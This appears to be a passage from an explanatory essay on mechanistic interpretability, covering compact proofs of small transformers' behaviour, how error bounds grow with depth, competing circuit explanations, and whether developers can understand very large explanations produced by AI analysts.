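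The simplest proof is to run the network on every list. With 64 possible numbers and lists of four, that takes almost 17 million runs. Understanding the network allows a shorter proof. These transformers find the largest number by attending to it, and how strongly they attend to it depends mainly on the largest number, the next largest and the last one in the list. We can therefore group lists that share these three numbers and check a worst case for each group, with at most 262,144 groups in this example.

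In a companion post (2024), the same researchers compare several proofs. The shorter ones use more knowledge of how the network works, but they guarantee less:

| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 1.1 trillion | 99.9% |
| Group lists by three numbers | 34 million | 98.5% |
| Treat each path through the network separately | 2 million | 83.2% |
| Also simplify the attention weights | 2 million | 80.6% |
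| Simplify further, including the direct path to the output | 2 million | 30.3% |

The last three proofs take about the same amount of computation here because the networks are so small. With a larger vocabulary, the heavily simplified proofs would save more computation.

The guarantees weaken because a proof must allow for everything the explanation leaves out. The attention weights in these networks nearly follow a single pattern, whose strength is about 7,440, while the next strongest is below 15. A short proof still can't ignore the weaker patterns. The weights are the product of four matrices, and a short proof tries to avoid the heavy computation of multiplying them out. It therefore has to bound the leftover noise in each matrix and assume that the noise combines in the worst possible way, which lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points in the researchers' best proofs.

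The problem gets worse with depth. Suppose a network carries a signal of size 1 through ten layers, the explanation of each layer is wrong by up to 0.01, and each layer can at most double the error it receives. The worst-case error is 0.01 after one layer, 0.03 after two, 0.07 after three and 10.23 after ten. That is ten times the signal, so the proof guarantees nothing. But if the layers leave earlier errors about the same size and the errors have random signs, the total is typically about 0.03, so the explanation could be excellent and still be impossible to prove with little compute.

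Some of what looks like noise may also be part of the mechanism. When a reader asked about replacing the leftover weights with random numbers, one of the researchers replied that the bound was about four standard deviations worse for the real noise than for random noise. In preliminary tests on other toy networks, accuracy fell almost as steeply with randomised noise as it did in the proofs. The guarantees for those networks seem to have been weak partly because the explanations were incomplete, and not only because the proofs were too cautious.

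Gross and colleagues suggest settling for average-case guarantees, or training the network to fit the explanation more closely, which is similar to Filan's answer to Shah. Others are still pursuing firm guarantees, as *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does for circuits found by automated search.

Modules could help if errors stopped at their boundaries. Suppose the signal in the ten-layer network should always be 0 or 1, and every second layer rounds it to the nearer of the two. The worst-case error then never exceeds 0.03 before rounding removes it, and a proof can treat each pair of layers separately. Logic gates in chips do the same by restoring their output to a clean high or low voltage. The plateaus that Apollo Research found in GPT-2 might have a similar but weaker effect. But the proof requires only the rounding, which a dense network could have without structural modules.

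### When several explanations fit

Two analysts can give different explanations of the same network and both be right. In 2025, researchers listed every candidate explanation of some very small networks trained on logical functions. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same network's behaviour, and that one circuit could have several interpretations.

The number of explanations can grow very quickly. A network that works in ten steps, with two interchangeable neurons for each step, would contain 2^10, or 1,024, equally small circuits, because any choice of one neuron per step is enough. An active neuron might also be read as either "yes" or "no" if the analyst adjusts the description of the next step to match. If all ten signals can be read either way, each circuit has 1,024 interpretations, which makes more than a million explanations in total. Adolfi and colleagues note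 that this kind of redundancy makes circuits easier to find but leaves the analyst with competing explanations.

Modules would make the choices easier to list. If ten pairs of interchangeable neurons each formed a module, an analyst could list 20 options, two per module, instead of 1,024 combinations. If the signals between modules had agreed meanings, most of the alternative readings would disappear too. The analyst still couldn't tell which of two interchangeable neurons is the "real" one, but that question may have no answer.

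Modular wiring can also give a reason to prefer one explanation. Like the extended mixed converter, a sorted converter with a middle layer can be split into two simple parts in infinitely many ways, but only one split gives each part a single connection. An analyst who looks for the fewest connections will choose that split without needing to know how people use the converter.

Haklay and colleagues test whether two attention heads are interchangeable by swapping their weights and measuring how much the model's predictions change. They score a grouping of heads from −1 to 1, where a high score means that heads are much more alike within groups than between them. Groups published by human experts scored between 0.02 and 0.21 on the five circuits tested, while random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18. The experts had therefore found something real, but their groups were not sharply separated.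 The agent's groups scored between −0.13 and 0.07 on average.

AI analysts are harder to supervise if a network allows many correct explanations. When developers compare several agents' explanations of the same network, disagreement doesn't show that any explanation is wrong. Agreement is also weak evidence that the explanations are correct if the agents learned the same published answer in training.

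### Who understands the network?

Suppose an AI analyst solves all these problems and produces a complete, accurate explanation with ten million interacting parts. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) holds that someone understands a phenomenon only when they grasp an accurate explanation of it. Compressing the facts isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original data but no easier to understand. By this standard, even if the AI analyst understood the network, the network's developers would not, because they could not grasp an explanation with so many parts.

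Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a network to an oracle when its workings are unknown, because people can believe it only for outside reasons, such as its record of being right. Developers would have to trust an unreadable explanation from an AI analyst in the same way, so they would still have the problem that interpretability was meant to solve. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if people can understand the methods that networks learn.

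For some purposes, developers wouldn't need to understand the network. To check whether it picks the largest number in a list, they need only a proof that a simple program can verify, whether a person or an AI wrote it. But somebody has to state exactly what the proof should guarantee. That is easy for picking the largest number but very hard for a property such as honesty, and an analyst who can't follow the explanation of the network may not notice that the stated property is the wrong one.

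A person could also ask the machine for a summary, then for more detail on any part of it. Different people could check different parts, as in Filan's answer about laptops. The explanation would then need modules even if the network had none, because each person must be able to check one part without reading the others. But if every part of the network's computation strongly affected every other, the machine couldn't write such an explanation truthfully. Each summary would have to leave out something important, and a reader would have no way of knowing what.
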